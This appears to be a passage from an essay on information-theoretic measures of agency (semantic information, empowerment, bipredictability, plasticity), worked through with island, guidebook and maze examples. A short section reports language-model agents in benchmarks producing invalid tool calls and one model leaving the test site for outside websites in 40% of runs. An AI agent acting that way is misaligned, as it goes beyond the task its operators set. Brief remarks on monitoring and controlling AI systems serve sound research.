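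The result also holds when success is not measured by survival. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, study simple controllers that must respond to unpredictable challenges. They prove that if different challenges need different responses, and no other causal route can produce those responses, then success requires information to pass through the controller. But they also construct controllers with identical information profiles and opposite outcomes, much as a thermostat wired backwards receives the same temperature readings as a working one.

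### Information that arrives along the way

Everything above concerns **stored semantic information**, which a system has at the start. A bacterium following a trail of nutrients gets most of its useful information later. To measure that, Kolchinsky and Wolpert use **transfer entropy**, the information that the environment's present state gives about the system's next state, beyond what the system's own present state already gives:

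T(Y→X) = I(Y_t; X_{t+1} | X_t) = H(X_{t+1} | X_t) − H(X_{t+1} | X_t, Y_t)

The autonomy measure A did the reverse, measuring what a system's own state adds to the environment's. If the wind is equally likely to blow from any of eight directions each day, independently of the day before, a weather vane that follows it has a transfer entropy of 3 bits per day. The guidebook's transfer entropy is zero because today's page already determines tomorrow's, so the island can add no information.

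**Observed semantic information** is the part of the transfer entropy that the system needs for its survival. To measure it, we scramble the system's responses to its environment at every step, rather than the information it starts with. Suppose a creature doesn't know which of two places has food but finds out by looking. Its stored semantic information is 0 bits and its observed semantic information is 1 bit, because if its observations were random it would go to the wrong place half the time. The weather vane lasts just as long if it points in random directions, so none of its 3 bits per day are observed semantic information. The recording go-kart also takes in a lot of information but needs none of it to survive.

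Transfer entropy alone does not establish that the environment caused anything. A falling barometer helps predict tomorrow's rain even when we know whether it is raining today, so there is transfer entropy from the barometer to the rain. LuValle and colleagues warn that prediction and causal effect are not generally interchangeable. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure is safer than transfer entropy because it counts a bit only if the bit affects viability when they intervene.

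### Simulated foragers and bacteria

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) applied the theory to a simulated forager in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*. The forager moves across a plain at constant speed, burns fuel and dies when its tank is empty. It can detect food up to 4 units away and collects any within 1 unit. When it detects food, it turns towards the food and moves in a straight line until it collects some. Viability is the forager's expected lifetime.

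They scrambled the forager's information by adding an error to its sense of direction. If the error is spread evenly over a fraction η of the full circle, each detection provides log₂(1/η) bits, so a sensor that can be wrong by up to 45° either way provides 2 bits. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels. Lifetimes hardly changed until the error reached about 14.5° either way, and then they fell steeply. The explanation is geometrical. A forager that is 14.5° off course for food at the edge of its range will still pass within 1 unit of it. The critical noise level is

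η = (1/π) arcsin(1/4) ≈ 0.08

which gives a threshold of about 3.6 bits per detection. Anything more precise is almost wasted. The threshold does not depend on the forager's speed or fuel consumption, and it was the same for all four search strategies they tried.

How much the information is worth, on the other hand, depends heavily on the food supply. For a forager with a useless sensor, the expected lifetime is

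V(0) = (s₀/μ) / (1 − v/v\*)

where s₀ is its initial fuel, μ is its rate of consumption, v is its speed, and v\* is the speed at which it would come across food as fast as it burned it. Starting with half a tank, a forager at 40% of v\* lives on average 0.83 times as long as a full tank would last without refuelling. At 90% it lives 5 times as long, and near v\* it is practically immortal without any information about where the food is.

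In *Semantic Information in MC* (MC stands for molecular communication), Brand, Wang and colleagues (2024) simulated a bacterium on a 10-by-10 grid. The bacterium swims straight while it detects at least as many nutrients as a moment before, and otherwise tumbles in a random direction. They limited the number of nutrients it could count, from nine down to zero, and measured the share of bacteria that survived. Lowering the limit to four made little difference, but survival dropped clearly at limits below four. Where food was scarcest, a limit of three kept survival within 10% of the maximum, because there were fewer nutrients to count.

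Bacteria that sensed nothing and tumbled constantly survived more often than bacteria fixed to one spot. Moving helped them even though they had no information about where to go. Measures of semantic information don't count this benefit, which is surely part of what we mean by being able to act.

Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank (2024), in *Exo-Daisy World*, modelled a planet on which black and white daisies keep the temperature steady by absorbing or reflecting light. They left out the scrambling because analysing every possible intervention is feasible only for the smallest systems. Their results therefore describe the correlation between the daisies and the planet without separating out the part of it that keeps the daisies alive.

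### The guidebook's score

To apply the test to the guidebook, we take the eight correct editions and shuffle them among the eight islands. On average, seven of the eight are now wrong for their islands. They yellow at the same rate, and damp and bookworms do the same damage. The value of the information is therefore 0, and so is the amount of semantic information, although the book stored 3 bits before the shuffle. The same applies to a closed encyclopaedia of any size. Unlike measures based on mutual information alone, this measure doesn't rise with every volume a library adds.

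The result is less secure if people read the book. Suppose readers throw away guidebooks that lead them to dry valleys, so that a correct copy has a 90% chance of surviving the year and a wrong one has a 50% chance. After shuffling, the average chance of survival is

(1/8 × 0.9) + (7/8 × 0.5) = 0.55

The information now raises the survival probability by 0.9 − 0.55 = 0.35, and all 3 bits are semantic, since losing any distinction between valleys would produce more wrong copies. The guidebook still does nothing, yet it has more than twice as much semantic information as the food-seeking creature.

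An obvious response is that the readers are the ones preserving the guidebook. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention a similar case, an artificial pancreas that measures a patient's blood sugar and delivers insulin. They suggest measuring a separate kind of semantic information for such cases, where a system survives because part of its environment makes observations. It would be sensible to treat the guidebook the same way. But the formula for stored semantic information does not distinguish between a system that uses its own information and one that others preserve because they find it useful.

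Books are even harder to exclude if the measure doesn't depend on viability. Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, scrambles information in the same way but measures how much the future of the whole system changes per bit scrambled. One of his examples is the Buddha's teachings, which changed the world but had little to do with the Buddha's own survival. He measures the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions that don't overlap.

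If a visitor reads the guidebook and follows it, scrambling the text lowers the chance of reaching water on the first trip from 1 to 1/8. The divergence is 0.72 bits, or 0.24 for each of the 3 bits scrambled. If nobody reads the book, scrambling it does not change the visitor's future, and the score is 0 as long as we leave the page itself out of the calculation. We have to leave it out because a misprint that lasts for a century also changes the system's future. Bartlett aims to measure meaning, not agency, and a high score for an influential text suits that aim.

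### Boundary, timescale and a strange forest

Researchers disagree about where viability comes from. Kolchinsky and Wolpert stress that the scientist chooses the viability function, although they hope to derive it from a system's dynamics one day. In their forager study, Sowinski and colleagues call viability endogenous, meaning that it comes from the system itself. Bartlett and colleagues, who include Kolchinsky, describe it as an emergent property of the dynamics. In the simulations, however, researchers chose how to measure viability. They made reasonable choices, using expected lifetime for the forager, the share of survivors for the bacteria and the share of habitable land covered for the daisies.

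Survival is also a narrow test of what matters to an agent. A chess player's knowledge of openings probably has no effect on how long the player lives, so all of it would count as meaningless. Kolchinsky and Wolpert defend the test by arguing that almost any goal requires staying in existence for a while. That makes survival a good common measure for rocks, cells and people, but it leaves out most of what people do with their knowledge.

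The score also depends on where the boundary between agent and environment is drawn. Sowinski and colleagues' daisy model had four variables: the areas of black and white daisies, the temperature and the brightness of the star. These can be divided into an agent and an environment in 14 ways, and treating the daisies as the agent was only the most natural one. The choice is especially important for agents that keep records outside themselves. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) reports that programs trained by trial and reward can write information into their surroundings and read it back, even when no objective directs them to. Suppose a bird hides food in one of eight trees, scratches that tree's bark and then forgets which tree it chose. The bird alone stores 0 bits about the food's location, but the bird and the scratched bark together store 3.

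The result also depends on the timescale. A well-fed bird can survive an hour in any forest, so its memories make no difference to its survival over an hour. They make no difference over a century either, because every bird dies by then wherever it is. For humans, Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest a timescale between 100 milliseconds, about the fastest reaction time, and 100 years.

Even if we choose all of these sensibly, there is still a problem with using stored semantic information to measure agency. Suppose the bird does remember which of the eight trees has its food. It has 3 bits of stored information about its own forest, all of them useful. If we carry it to a strange forest while it sleeps, its memory has no correlation with anything there, so it wakes up with 0 bits of stored semantic information. Nothing inside the bird has changed, and it can still fly, look around and choose where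 to search, but by this measure it has lost its agency. The measure describes how well the bird's memory fits a place, and the visitor who arrives on the island without a guidebook also scores zero.

Observed semantic information does better, because the bird gains it by looking for food in the new forest. But the score still depends on how much food the forest has. It is zero if there are berries on every branch, because the bird would survive with its eyes shut, and also if there is no food, because nothing the bird sees can save it.

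## Counting what actions can change: empowerment

When we carried the sleeping bird to a strange forest, it lost its stored semantic information, but it could still fly to any of eight trees and see which one it had reached. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed a way to measure this kind of ability. They wanted a quantity that any organism or robot could try to increase when it had no task, and they noticed that many advantages amount to having more options. A high-ranking chimpanzee can choose from more mates, a person with money can take up more activities, and good players of the board game Othello try to keep many moves available.

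Their measure, **empowerment**, treats the world as a communication channel from an agent's actions to its own later observations. The agent carries out a sequence of n actions, A₁ to Aₙ, and then takes a reading Oₙ from its sensors. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

E = max I(A₁…Aₙ; Oₙ), taken over all choices of p(a₁…aₙ)

If an agent has a hundred actions but observes the same result from all of them, its empowerment is 0 bits, because the observation carries no information about which action it took. An agent with only two actions has 1 bit of empowerment if each action reliably produces a different observation.

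Because of the maximisation, empowerment measures what an agent could do. A visitor who always walks to valley one leaves no uncertainty about the destination, so the mutual information between destination and arrival is 0 bits, even though seven other paths are open. To calculate empowerment, we ignore the visitor's habits and use the mix of destinations that gives the highest mutual information. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment* that even an agent that seeks high empowerment would not follow this mix. It would move to places where it had many options, without necessarily using them.

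The calculation is also an intervention, because we set the actions ourselves. A shared cause of the actions and the observations therefore can't raise the score.

The score depends on the horizon, n. On an unlimited grid where an agent can stay put or step to one of four neighbouring cells, it can reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five. Its empowerment is therefore 2.32, 3.70 and 5.93 bits. Klyubin and colleagues then added a box. An immovable box blocked a few cells and reduced the five-step score to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent could push raised the score to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could choose the box's final position as well as its own. But if the agent's sensors didn't register the movable box, the score was 5.93 bits wherever the agent started.

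In this version, the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance. Abel and colleagues prefer a later version, by Capdepuy, in which each action can depend on earlier observations. It uses directed information, which adds up what the actions so far reveal about each new observation, beyond what earlier observations already revealed:

I(A→O) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁)

This version counts whole histories, not just the last reading. A visitor with time to go to two valleys in turn scores 3 bits if only the final position counts, but 6 bits if both stops count. We can therefore compare scores only if they come from the same version.

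### The visitor, the guidebook and a locked gate

When every action has exactly one result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of results the agent can reach and tell apart. Given a day to walk, the visitor can reach any of the eight valleys and recognise it on arrival, so the visitor's empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The guidebook has no actions, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits, and the same is true of an encyclopaedia of any size. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) describes a system with no empowerment as unable to "throw a stone", because no choice of its own would have changed what happened.

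The guidebook stores 3 bits of information about where the water is, and the visitor has 3 bits of empowerment over where they will be. The two amounts are equal only because the island has eight valleys.

The visitor's score falls if fewer places are within reach, if the visitor can't tell them apart, or if walking towards a valley doesn't reliably lead there.

| Change to the island or visitor | Results the visitor can reach and tell apart | Empowerment |
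|---|---|---|
| None | 8 valleys | 3 bits |
| A locked gate closes off four valleys | 4 valleys | 2 bits |
| The visitor has the strength to reach only two valleys | 2 valleys | 1 bit |
| Haze makes the valleys look alike in pairs | 4 pairs | 2 bits |
| One walk in ten ends in a wrong valley, at random | 8 valleys, unreliably | 2.25 bits |
| A broken leg prevents any movement | 1 place | 0 bits |

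The 2.25 bits come from the same sum as for the guidebook with a misprint in one copy out of ten.

Empowerment is harder to calculate when noise affects some actions more than others. Suppose seven paths are reliable, but the path to valley eight floods half the time, and leads to valley one when it does. The best mix uses this path half as often as the path to valley two, and the visitor's empowerment is log₂ 7.25, or about 2.86 bits. The standard method for finding such mixes, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, starts with equal chances for all actions, then repeatedly shifts probability toward the actions whose results differ most from the average result.

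Haze lowers the score even though the visitor can still walk to all eight valleys. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) proves that, in general, an agent's power over its own observations is limited by how well it can sense the world. Whether a measure of agency should have this limit is debatable, since someone who posts a letter may change a stranger's life and never hear about it. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) notes that early studies assumed the agent could see the whole state of the world. Under that assumption, empowerment measures influence on the world itself, and the visitor in the haze has 3 bits again.

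### Seven switches and no way to reach a goal

We can calculate empowerment without knowing an agent's goals, but this also means that the visitor would still have 3 bits if all eight valleys were dry.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give a sharper example. A person has three moves and one of four possible goals. In one arrangement, a robot lets the person operate seven switches but blocks the way to all four goals. The person can flip one switch or none at each move, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. In the other, the switches are frozen and the person can reach any of the goals, but only 13 histories are possible, or 3.70 bits.

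A robot that tried to maximise the person's empowerment would choose the switchboard. The switchboard's advantage would grow without limit as switches or moves were added, although the person could still achieve nothing they wanted.

### Cheese or shock in a T-shaped maze

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, used empowerment to grade a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze. One arm has cheese and the other gives a shock, with even odds of which is which. The agent can go left, go right or visit a cue that points towards the cheese. Once it enters an arm, it can't leave, and it will keep seeing the same thing whatever it does.

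The agent follows active inference, a neuroscience theory that organisms choose actions they expect to bring preferred observations and reduce their uncertainty. Wilson and colleagues gave the agent correct beliefs about how the maze works, a liking for cheese and an aversion to shocks. They then used those beliefs to calculate how much its next action could affect its next observation.

| Position | What the agent expects from its three actions | Empowerment | Grade of agency |
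|---|---|---|---|
| In an arm | The same observation from all three | 0 bits | Zero |
| At the start | Cheese or shock with even odds from either arm; a sign from the cue | 1 bit | Intermediate |
| At the cue, after reading the sign | Cheese from one arm, shock from the other, the sign from staying | 1.58 bits | High |

At the start, left and right count as a single action, because the agent expects the same odds from both. After it reads the sign, it expects different odds from each, so the number of distinguishable actions rises from two to three.

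Wilson and colleagues present the grades as different types of agency, but all three scores belong to one model at different points in the maze. The agent's design has some effect on its score, since an agent with faulty beliefs might walk straight into an arm. But a well-designed agent reads the sign, eats the cheese it wanted, and as a result drops from the highest grade to the lowest. Wilson and colleagues also suggest that only physical constraints can control a zero-agency AI system, while controlling a high-agency one requires engaging with its preferences. This advice would be hard to apply here, because the same agent would need different controls from one move to the next.

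They distinguish this potential empowerment from actual empowerment, which counts only the options that an agent's preferences leave open. In an example they borrow from Polani, a footballer could kick the ball in many directions, but in front of an open goal only one shot is worth taking. The cheese-loving agent has 0 bits of actual empowerment at every point, because it always reads the sign and then goes to the cheese. Decisive agents would get the lowest scores on this measure, which is a good reason to keep the maximisation.

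### Bipredictability, or measuring what happens

Hafez, Nazeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence*, do without the maximisation and measure an interaction as it actually unfolds. Let S be the state that an agent acts on, A its action and S′ the state that follows. Their **bipredictability** is

P = I(S,A; S′) / [H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)]

The numerator is how well the state and the action together predict the result. It splits into two parts:

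I(S,A; S′) = I(S; S′) + I(A; S′ | S)

The first part is passive predictability, what we could predict without knowing the action. The second part is what knowing the action adds to the prediction. Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, measures a similar contribution by comparing the prediction errors of two models, only one of which is given the action.

P can't exceed 1/2, because the shared information can't exceed either H(S) + H(A) or H(S′), and the smaller of these is at most half of the total. A simulated double pendulum, which takes no actions, averaged about 0.48, while twenty-one programs that had learned to control a simulated running robot averaged 0.33. Hafez and colleagues attribute the lower figure to agency, because being able to choose actions makes an interaction less predictable. But part of the drop may be because including actions adds H(A) to the denominator. If the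 three entropies are equal, P can't exceed 1/3.

Three cases from the island show that P alone doesn't rank agents. Each visitor is equally likely to start in any of the eight valleys, and the guidebook is equally likely to be any of the eight editions.

| Case | Passive predictability | Added by the action | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed guidebook | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Visitor who picks one of the eight valleys at random each day | 0 bits | 3 bits | 3/9 = 0.33 |
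| Visitor who always walks on to the next valley | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3/9 = 0.33 |

Hafez and colleagues set three conditions for agency instead of using P as a score. There must be choice, H(A|S) > 0, so the state must not completely determine the action. The action must have an effect, I(A; S′|S) > 0. There must also be a difference between how well we can predict results from causes and causes from results. The visitor who wanders at random meets all three conditions, while the guidebook and the visitor with a fixed route meet none. Someone who knows where the water is and always goes there also has no choice in this sense, so the definition would exclude some of the clearest cases of agency.

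Hafez and colleagues argue that intelligence requires three further capacities. A system must learn, which makes its interactions more predictable. It must also monitor P over time and be able to change what it can observe, do and bring about. They conclude that current AI systems have agency but not intelligence, because designers fix the systems' inputs and outputs and the systems don't compute P for themselves. This definition of intelligence is demanding, since a system could outperform people at every task without meeting it.

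Bipredictability (P) is more convincing as an alarm. In *The Informational Cost of Agency*, Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026) contrast it with empowerment, which has no fixed upper limit and which researchers usually maximise during training. An operator can compare P with its normal level while a system runs. In 168 trials with disturbances such as extra forces or noisy sensors, P and its related measures detected 89% of them on average, while monitoring the robot's reward detected 44%.

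### Empowerment in language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, estimated empowerment for language models that browse websites and use software tools. Nobody can try every sequence of words a model might produce, so they also dropped the maximisation. Their measure, effective empowerment, is the mutual information between a model's action and a later state, given the present state. A model that always did the same thing in a given state would score 0, but these models pursued many different goals, so their actions varied.

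Different sentences can describe the same state, so they couldn't just count how often each observation followed each action. They trained a network to turn text into compact numerical codes and to pick out the observation that came later from others drawn at random. The network did this once with the action and once without it. The estimate is the average difference between the two scores. In two small text games, where they could also calculate effective empowerment directly, the estimates and the calculated values had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94.

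One game was moving around a grid with boxes, and the other was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with disks on three rods. When Song and colleagues stopped asking the models to reason before acting, empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits on the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle. On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, models with higher empowerment earned more reward in three of the four areas, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. Shopping tasks showed no such relationship, perhaps because they depended more on reasoning about prices, and the correlation for all areas together was only 0.39. In simulated customer service for an airline, three sizes of the model Qwen2.5 had empowerment scores of 0.59, 0.71 and 0.74, in the same order as their rewards.

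The failures are more informative about the measure. In a retail version of the customer-service test, all three models failed at least 93% of the tasks, and the smaller ones had higher empowerment. They invented many kinds of invalid tool call, each with its own error message, so their actions had a lot of influence on what they saw next. On the Reddit tasks in WebArena, one model left the test site for outside websites in 40% of its runs, and its empowerment score stayed high while it failed at its task. Both are real versions of the switchboard, where actions have many distinguishable results but nobody wants any of them. The models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones would get different scores, but the same fault could affect their scores too.

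Song and colleagues see a use for the measure in spotting moments when an agent gains power. They removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so that the agent had to find a password and type it in. Valid login entries scored 0.268 bits on average, and invalid ones scored −0.094. (True mutual information can't be negative, but their approximation can.)

### The prisoner

If we lock the visitor in a cell with room to stand in only two places, the visitor's empowerment over location falls from 3 bits to 1. If we tie the visitor to a chair, it falls to 0, the same as the guidebook's, even though confining people doesn't turn them into objects.

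Salge and colleagues would expect the prisoner to score low, because they want empowerment to explain why people prefer to be free. They introduce it by asking whether you would rather be rich or poor, healthy or sick, free or imprisoned. Empowerment is also meant to be 0 for an animal that a predator has eaten, since all its actions then have the same effect. But the guidebook and the person in the chair also score 0, so empowerment does not distinguish them from the dead animal.

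One remedy is the average empowerment defined by Salge and colleagues, which weights the empowerment in each state of the world by that state's probability. Someone who spends one day in ten in the cell and the rest on the island has an average of (0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 3) = 2.8 bits. This helps when a prison sentence is short, but someone serving life will probably never leave the cell, so their average is still 1 bit.

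We could instead test everyone in the same set of situations, including ones they are unlikely to encounter. The life prisoner would then score as high as a free person with the same abilities, because either could walk to all eight valleys if we put them on the island. The guidebook would still score 0 in every situation. This fits the view of Kagan and colleagues that locking someone up doesn't reduce their capacity for agency. But somebody has to choose the situations, and the choice can decide the ranking. For example, a person has more empowerment than a fish if we test both on land, but less if we test both in the deep sea.

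I would treat the ordinary score as a measure of someone's present power, and the prisoner's 1 bit is correct in that sense. Comparing people with books requires averaging the score over shared situations.

### What counts as an action?

The guidebook scored 0 because we decided it has no actions. Suppose we call the valley's name on the page the guidebook's action and tomorrow's page its observation. As with the causal version of A\*, the guidebook then gets 3 bits, as many as the visitor.

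A book doesn't do its own printing, but the formula can't express that. Klyubin and colleagues describe the agent in their model as having "free will", meaning that its actions don't depend on the state of the system. The calculation assumes this freedom for anything we label as an action. If we count the positions of the steering wheel and pedals as a car's actions, an empty car has as much empowerment as one with a driver.

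The mathematics doesn't distinguish the agent from its surroundings. For Abel and colleagues, an agent is a rule that turns past exchanges into actions, and an environment is a rule that turns past exchanges into observations. Swapping the labels "action" and "observation" turns every environment into an agent. They suggest that a system is an agent if and only if it has both empowerment and plasticity, where plasticity is the influence of its observations on its later actions. But they prove that each side's plasticity equals the other side's empowerment, so whenever the visitor passes this test, the island passes too.

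The choice of observations can change the score as much as the choice of actions. In a standard software version of the T-maze, the agent also observes its position, so left and right have different results from the start and its empowerment is already at the maximum. Wilson and colleagues had to build a simpler maze to show the rise from 1 bit to 1.58. They suggest counting only the observations that an agent has preferences about. A visitor who cared only about finding water would then have two possible results, wet or dry, and at most 1 bit of empowerment. This would also deal with the useless switches, but we would need to know what an agent wants before we could measure its agency.

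Without a restriction like this, empowerment is a poor way to find agents in an unlabelled physical record. If we treat the settings of a thousand light switches as both actions and observations, the switches have 1,000 bits of empowerment, while a person with time to flip at most one of them has about 10 bits.

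## A person stranded in an unfamiliar place

The visitor had 3 bits of empowerment because they could walk to any valley and recognise it on arrival. Knowing where the water was would not have changed that figure. But stranded people usually want something they don't yet know how to get, and their influence over whether they get it may well depend on what they know.

Suppose we take the guidebook and the visitor to a second island, which also has water in only one of its eight valleys. The water's location is unrelated to its location on the first island, so the guidebook stores 0 bits about it. The visitor also starts with 0 bits. The two therefore score the same on stored information, whereas the book scored higher on the first island.

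### Checking one valley at a time

The difference appears once the visitor starts walking. Suppose they check one valley per move. The first valley has water with probability 1/8, and in that case they gain all 3 bits at once. Otherwise seven valleys remain, so their uncertainty falls only from 3 bits to log₂ 7, or 2.81, a gain of 0.19 bits. On average, the first look is worth

(1/8 × 3) + (7/8 × 0.19) = 0.54 bits

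The same reasoning works for any number of looks k from 0 to 7. With probability (8 − k)/8 the visitor has seen only dry valleys and still has 8 − k to choose from, so their average stored information is

I(k) = 3 − ((8 − k)/8) × log₂(8 − k)

| Valleys checked | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor | 0 | 0.54 | 1.06 | 1.55 | 2 | 2.41 | 2.75 | 3 |
| Guidebook | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

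Seven looks are enough because, if all seven valleys are dry, the water must be in the eighth.

If the visitor then wrote the valley's name in the guidebook's margin, both would store 3 bits. They would again be equal when measured by stored information, although only the visitor had walked anywhere.

### Local and general information

Anyone stranded on an island already knows something about it. An adult, for example, knows that water runs downhill and that plants need it. Perhaps the person scores 0 only because we are leaving this knowledge out.

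The score of 0 bits measures **local information**, which is about how this island differs from others. That water runs downhill is **general information**, which is about what islands have in common. It doesn't identify a valley alone, so the visitor's initial score stays at 0, but it can make a look around much more informative. Suppose the visitor can see from the beach which valley is lowest, and that the lowest valley has the water on nine islands in ten. On the rest, the water is equally likely to be in any of the other seven valleys. A visitor who knows this gains 2.25 bits from one glance, by the same calculation as for the guidebook with a misprint in one copy out of ten, and reaches the water after 1.4 moves on average instead of 4.5. A visitor who doesn't know it learns nothing about the water from the same view.

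The rule itself counts as stored information only if it varies across the worlds we consider. If water runs downhill in all of them, a brain's knowledge of this fact adds 0 bits, like the careless printer's page, which was the same whatever the island was like. If water collected in the lowest valley in half of the worlds and in the highest valley in the other half, knowing which valley it collected in would add 1 bit.

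But widening the range in this way doesn't help the visitor outrank an encyclopaedia, because the encyclopaedia's article on rivers still applies on a new island, just as the visitor's general knowledge does.

General information can also be wrong. Suppose the visitor trusts the rule about the lowest valley on an island where that valley is always dry, and the other seven are equally likely to have the water. They waste their first move, see that the valley is dry, and then search the others as they would have without the rule. On average, they need 5 moves to reach the water instead of 4.5.

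The visitor can still walk, tell water from dry ground, remember which valleys they have tried and choose the next one accordingly. Even this relies on some regularity in the world. If the water moved to a random valley every night, remembering the dry ones would be useless, and every search method would have the same 1/8 chance of success each day. But no particular belief about water seems necessary for agency, since we would still call the visitor an agent on an island where everything they believed about water was false.

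### Scoring what a thing could learn

Given the table above, we could measure the capacity to acquire information instead of the amount already stored. Over seven moves, the visitor can acquire 3 bits about the water on any such island, while a closed guidebook can acquire none. A person's score would no longer fall to zero when they went somewhere new, and a library's score would no longer rise with each book it bought.

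A camera scores higher than the visitor when agency is measured by information. On a mast above the island, it can photograph all eight valleys at once and acquire the 3 bits in a single exposure. If its image has a million pixels, each either black or white, it can take in up to a million bits per exposure. The visitor's eyes also take in a great deal, but counting that would only compare the visitor's optics with the camera's. The camera can't steer, and Abel and colleagues describe such a system as "just absorbing".

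None of the camera's behaviour depends on the picture. This is the reason to measure plasticity, the influence of a thing's observations on its later actions.

### How plasticity works

In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel and colleagues set out their requirements for a definition of plasticity before choosing a formula. The definition should be mathematically precise and simple to state, and it should assume only an agent and an environment that exchange symbols from two finite sets. It should work for any stretch of time, with or without a particular environment in mind. The score should never be negative. It should be zero for an agent unaffected by its observations, such as one that always takes the same action, and otherwise proportional to their influence. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that these requirements don't single out one formula.

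They build on **directed information**, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990. We have already used it to measure the influence of actions on observations. In the other direction, when the agent acts first, it is

I(O→A) = Σ I(O₁…Oᵢ₋₁; Aᵢ | A₁…Aᵢ₋₁)

Each term measures, in bits, how much past observations reduce uncertainty about the next action when all the past actions are already known. Transfer entropy, in the form we used for the weather vane, is similar but uses only the previous step.

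Massey's formula covers two sequences of equal length that both begin at the first time step. Abel and colleagues generalise it to any two windows, so we can calculate how much a visitor's observations this morning influence their actions this afternoon. The generalised formula also accounts for what came before the windows, to avoid mistaking a shared cause for influence. If something the visitor saw at dawn determined both what they saw later in the morning and what they did in the afternoon, the formula attributes no influence to the later sight. This correction works only if the shared cause is in the record of actions and observations, so Abel and colleagues are cautious about equating directed information with the causal effect of an intervention.

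An agent's plasticity is the largest value of this directed information over a chosen set of environments. If the set contains only one environment, plasticity is the value in that environment, and adding more environments can never lower it. Abel and colleagues prove that plasticity is zero in every environment for an agent that follows a fixed script, or whose actions depend only on the time or on its own earlier actions. In two small experiments where a learning program chose between two slot machines, they also found that the program's plasticity fell as its choices became more random, reaching zero when they were completely random. Programs that started with optimistic expectations tried more things and had more empowerment.

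If the visitor checks the valleys in numerical order and stays put once they find water, they follow one of eight equally likely routes over eight moves. What they see determines the route, so their plasticity is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A visitor who followed the same list of valleys whatever they saw would have a plasticity of 0 bits.

These 3 bits arise only when all eight possible versions of the island are considered together. Each version is deterministic, so the same walk always leads to the same observations. Someone who knew the island and the visitor's past moves could work out everything the visitor had seen, and the observations would add no information. Abel and colleagues prove that plasticity is zero in every deterministic environment. They concede that this may look puzzling, but argue that an environment that could not have turned out differently gives the agent nothing to react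 to. They also mention a variant that measures the influence of observations on an agent's memory or beliefs instead of its actions. That would solve the puzzle for agents with limited memory, but the camera would then also count as having plasticity, because its pictures are a kind of memory.

### Why plasticity and empowerment compete

Massey and a co-author proved in 2005 that directed information obeys a conservation law:

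I(A₁…Aₙ; O₁…Oₙ) = I(A→O) + I(O→A)

All the information that actions and observations share divides into influence in one direction and influence in the other. Abel and colleagues prove a version for arbitrary windows and derive a limit from it:

empowerment + plasticity ≤ m

Here both quantities are calculated for one particular agent over the same stretch of time, without maximising over what the agent could have done. Over n exchanges, neither side can send more than n × log₂(number of its symbols) bits, and the limit m is the smaller of these two amounts. Abel and colleagues also show that either quantity can reach the limit, but only if the other is zero.

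On the first island, for example, the visitor could recognise each of the eight valleys. If they pick a valley at random each day, their choice determines what they see, which gives 3 bits of empowerment per day. With eight actions and eight observations, empowerment and plasticity can total at most 3 bits per day, so plasticity must be zero, as expected for a visitor who moves at random and is not reacting to anything.

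Abel and colleagues illustrate the cases in between with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and the light goes on and off at random. In the room at the other end, the lever controls the light completely. The mouse gets the most new information in the first of these rooms and has the most control in the second. (A mouse that slept through the flashing would still have no plasticity, because the light has to change what it does.)

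The limit doesn't force a trade-off on every agent. Abel and colleagues point out that an agent with little plasticity and little empowerment can gain more of both. The limit also applies only within a single stretch of time, so an agent can alternate between causing varied results and responding to them. In a discussion of this work, the psychologist Alison Gopnik noted that many animals start life with high plasticity and low empowerment and gradually shift the other way. The stranded visitor goes through a similar but much smaller shift in a week of learning one place.

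Under the conservation law, the visitor who stops at the water has 0 bits of empowerment, which is odd because they found the water by walking to it. Their actions and observations share 3 bits, and all 3 count as plasticity. Someone who knew this visitor's method and everything they had seen so far could predict their next move exactly, so learning the move wouldn't help predict the next observation. The cheese-loving agent in the T-shaped maze scored 0 bits without the maximisation for the same reason, and allowing for feedback doesn't remove the problem.

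Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, studied an agent that tries to be as plastic as possible. In a small world with two states and two actions, their method produced a policy with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment. In a larger world, the agent could enter a room where it could walk freely or one that moved it to a random square whatever it did, and it chose the random room. The method adds up information step by step, which doesn't exactly match the definition given by Abel and colleagues, but the choice makes sense under either. An agent has more to react to in a place it can't predict, so a stranded person with the same aim would avoid shelter and walk about in a storm.

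### A relay that repeats its input

A relay that repeats each symbol it receives is the clearest counterexample to plasticity as a measure of agency. If its inputs are fair coin tosses, each of its actions after the first copies the previous toss, so it has 7 bits of plasticity over eight steps, compared with the visitor's 3.

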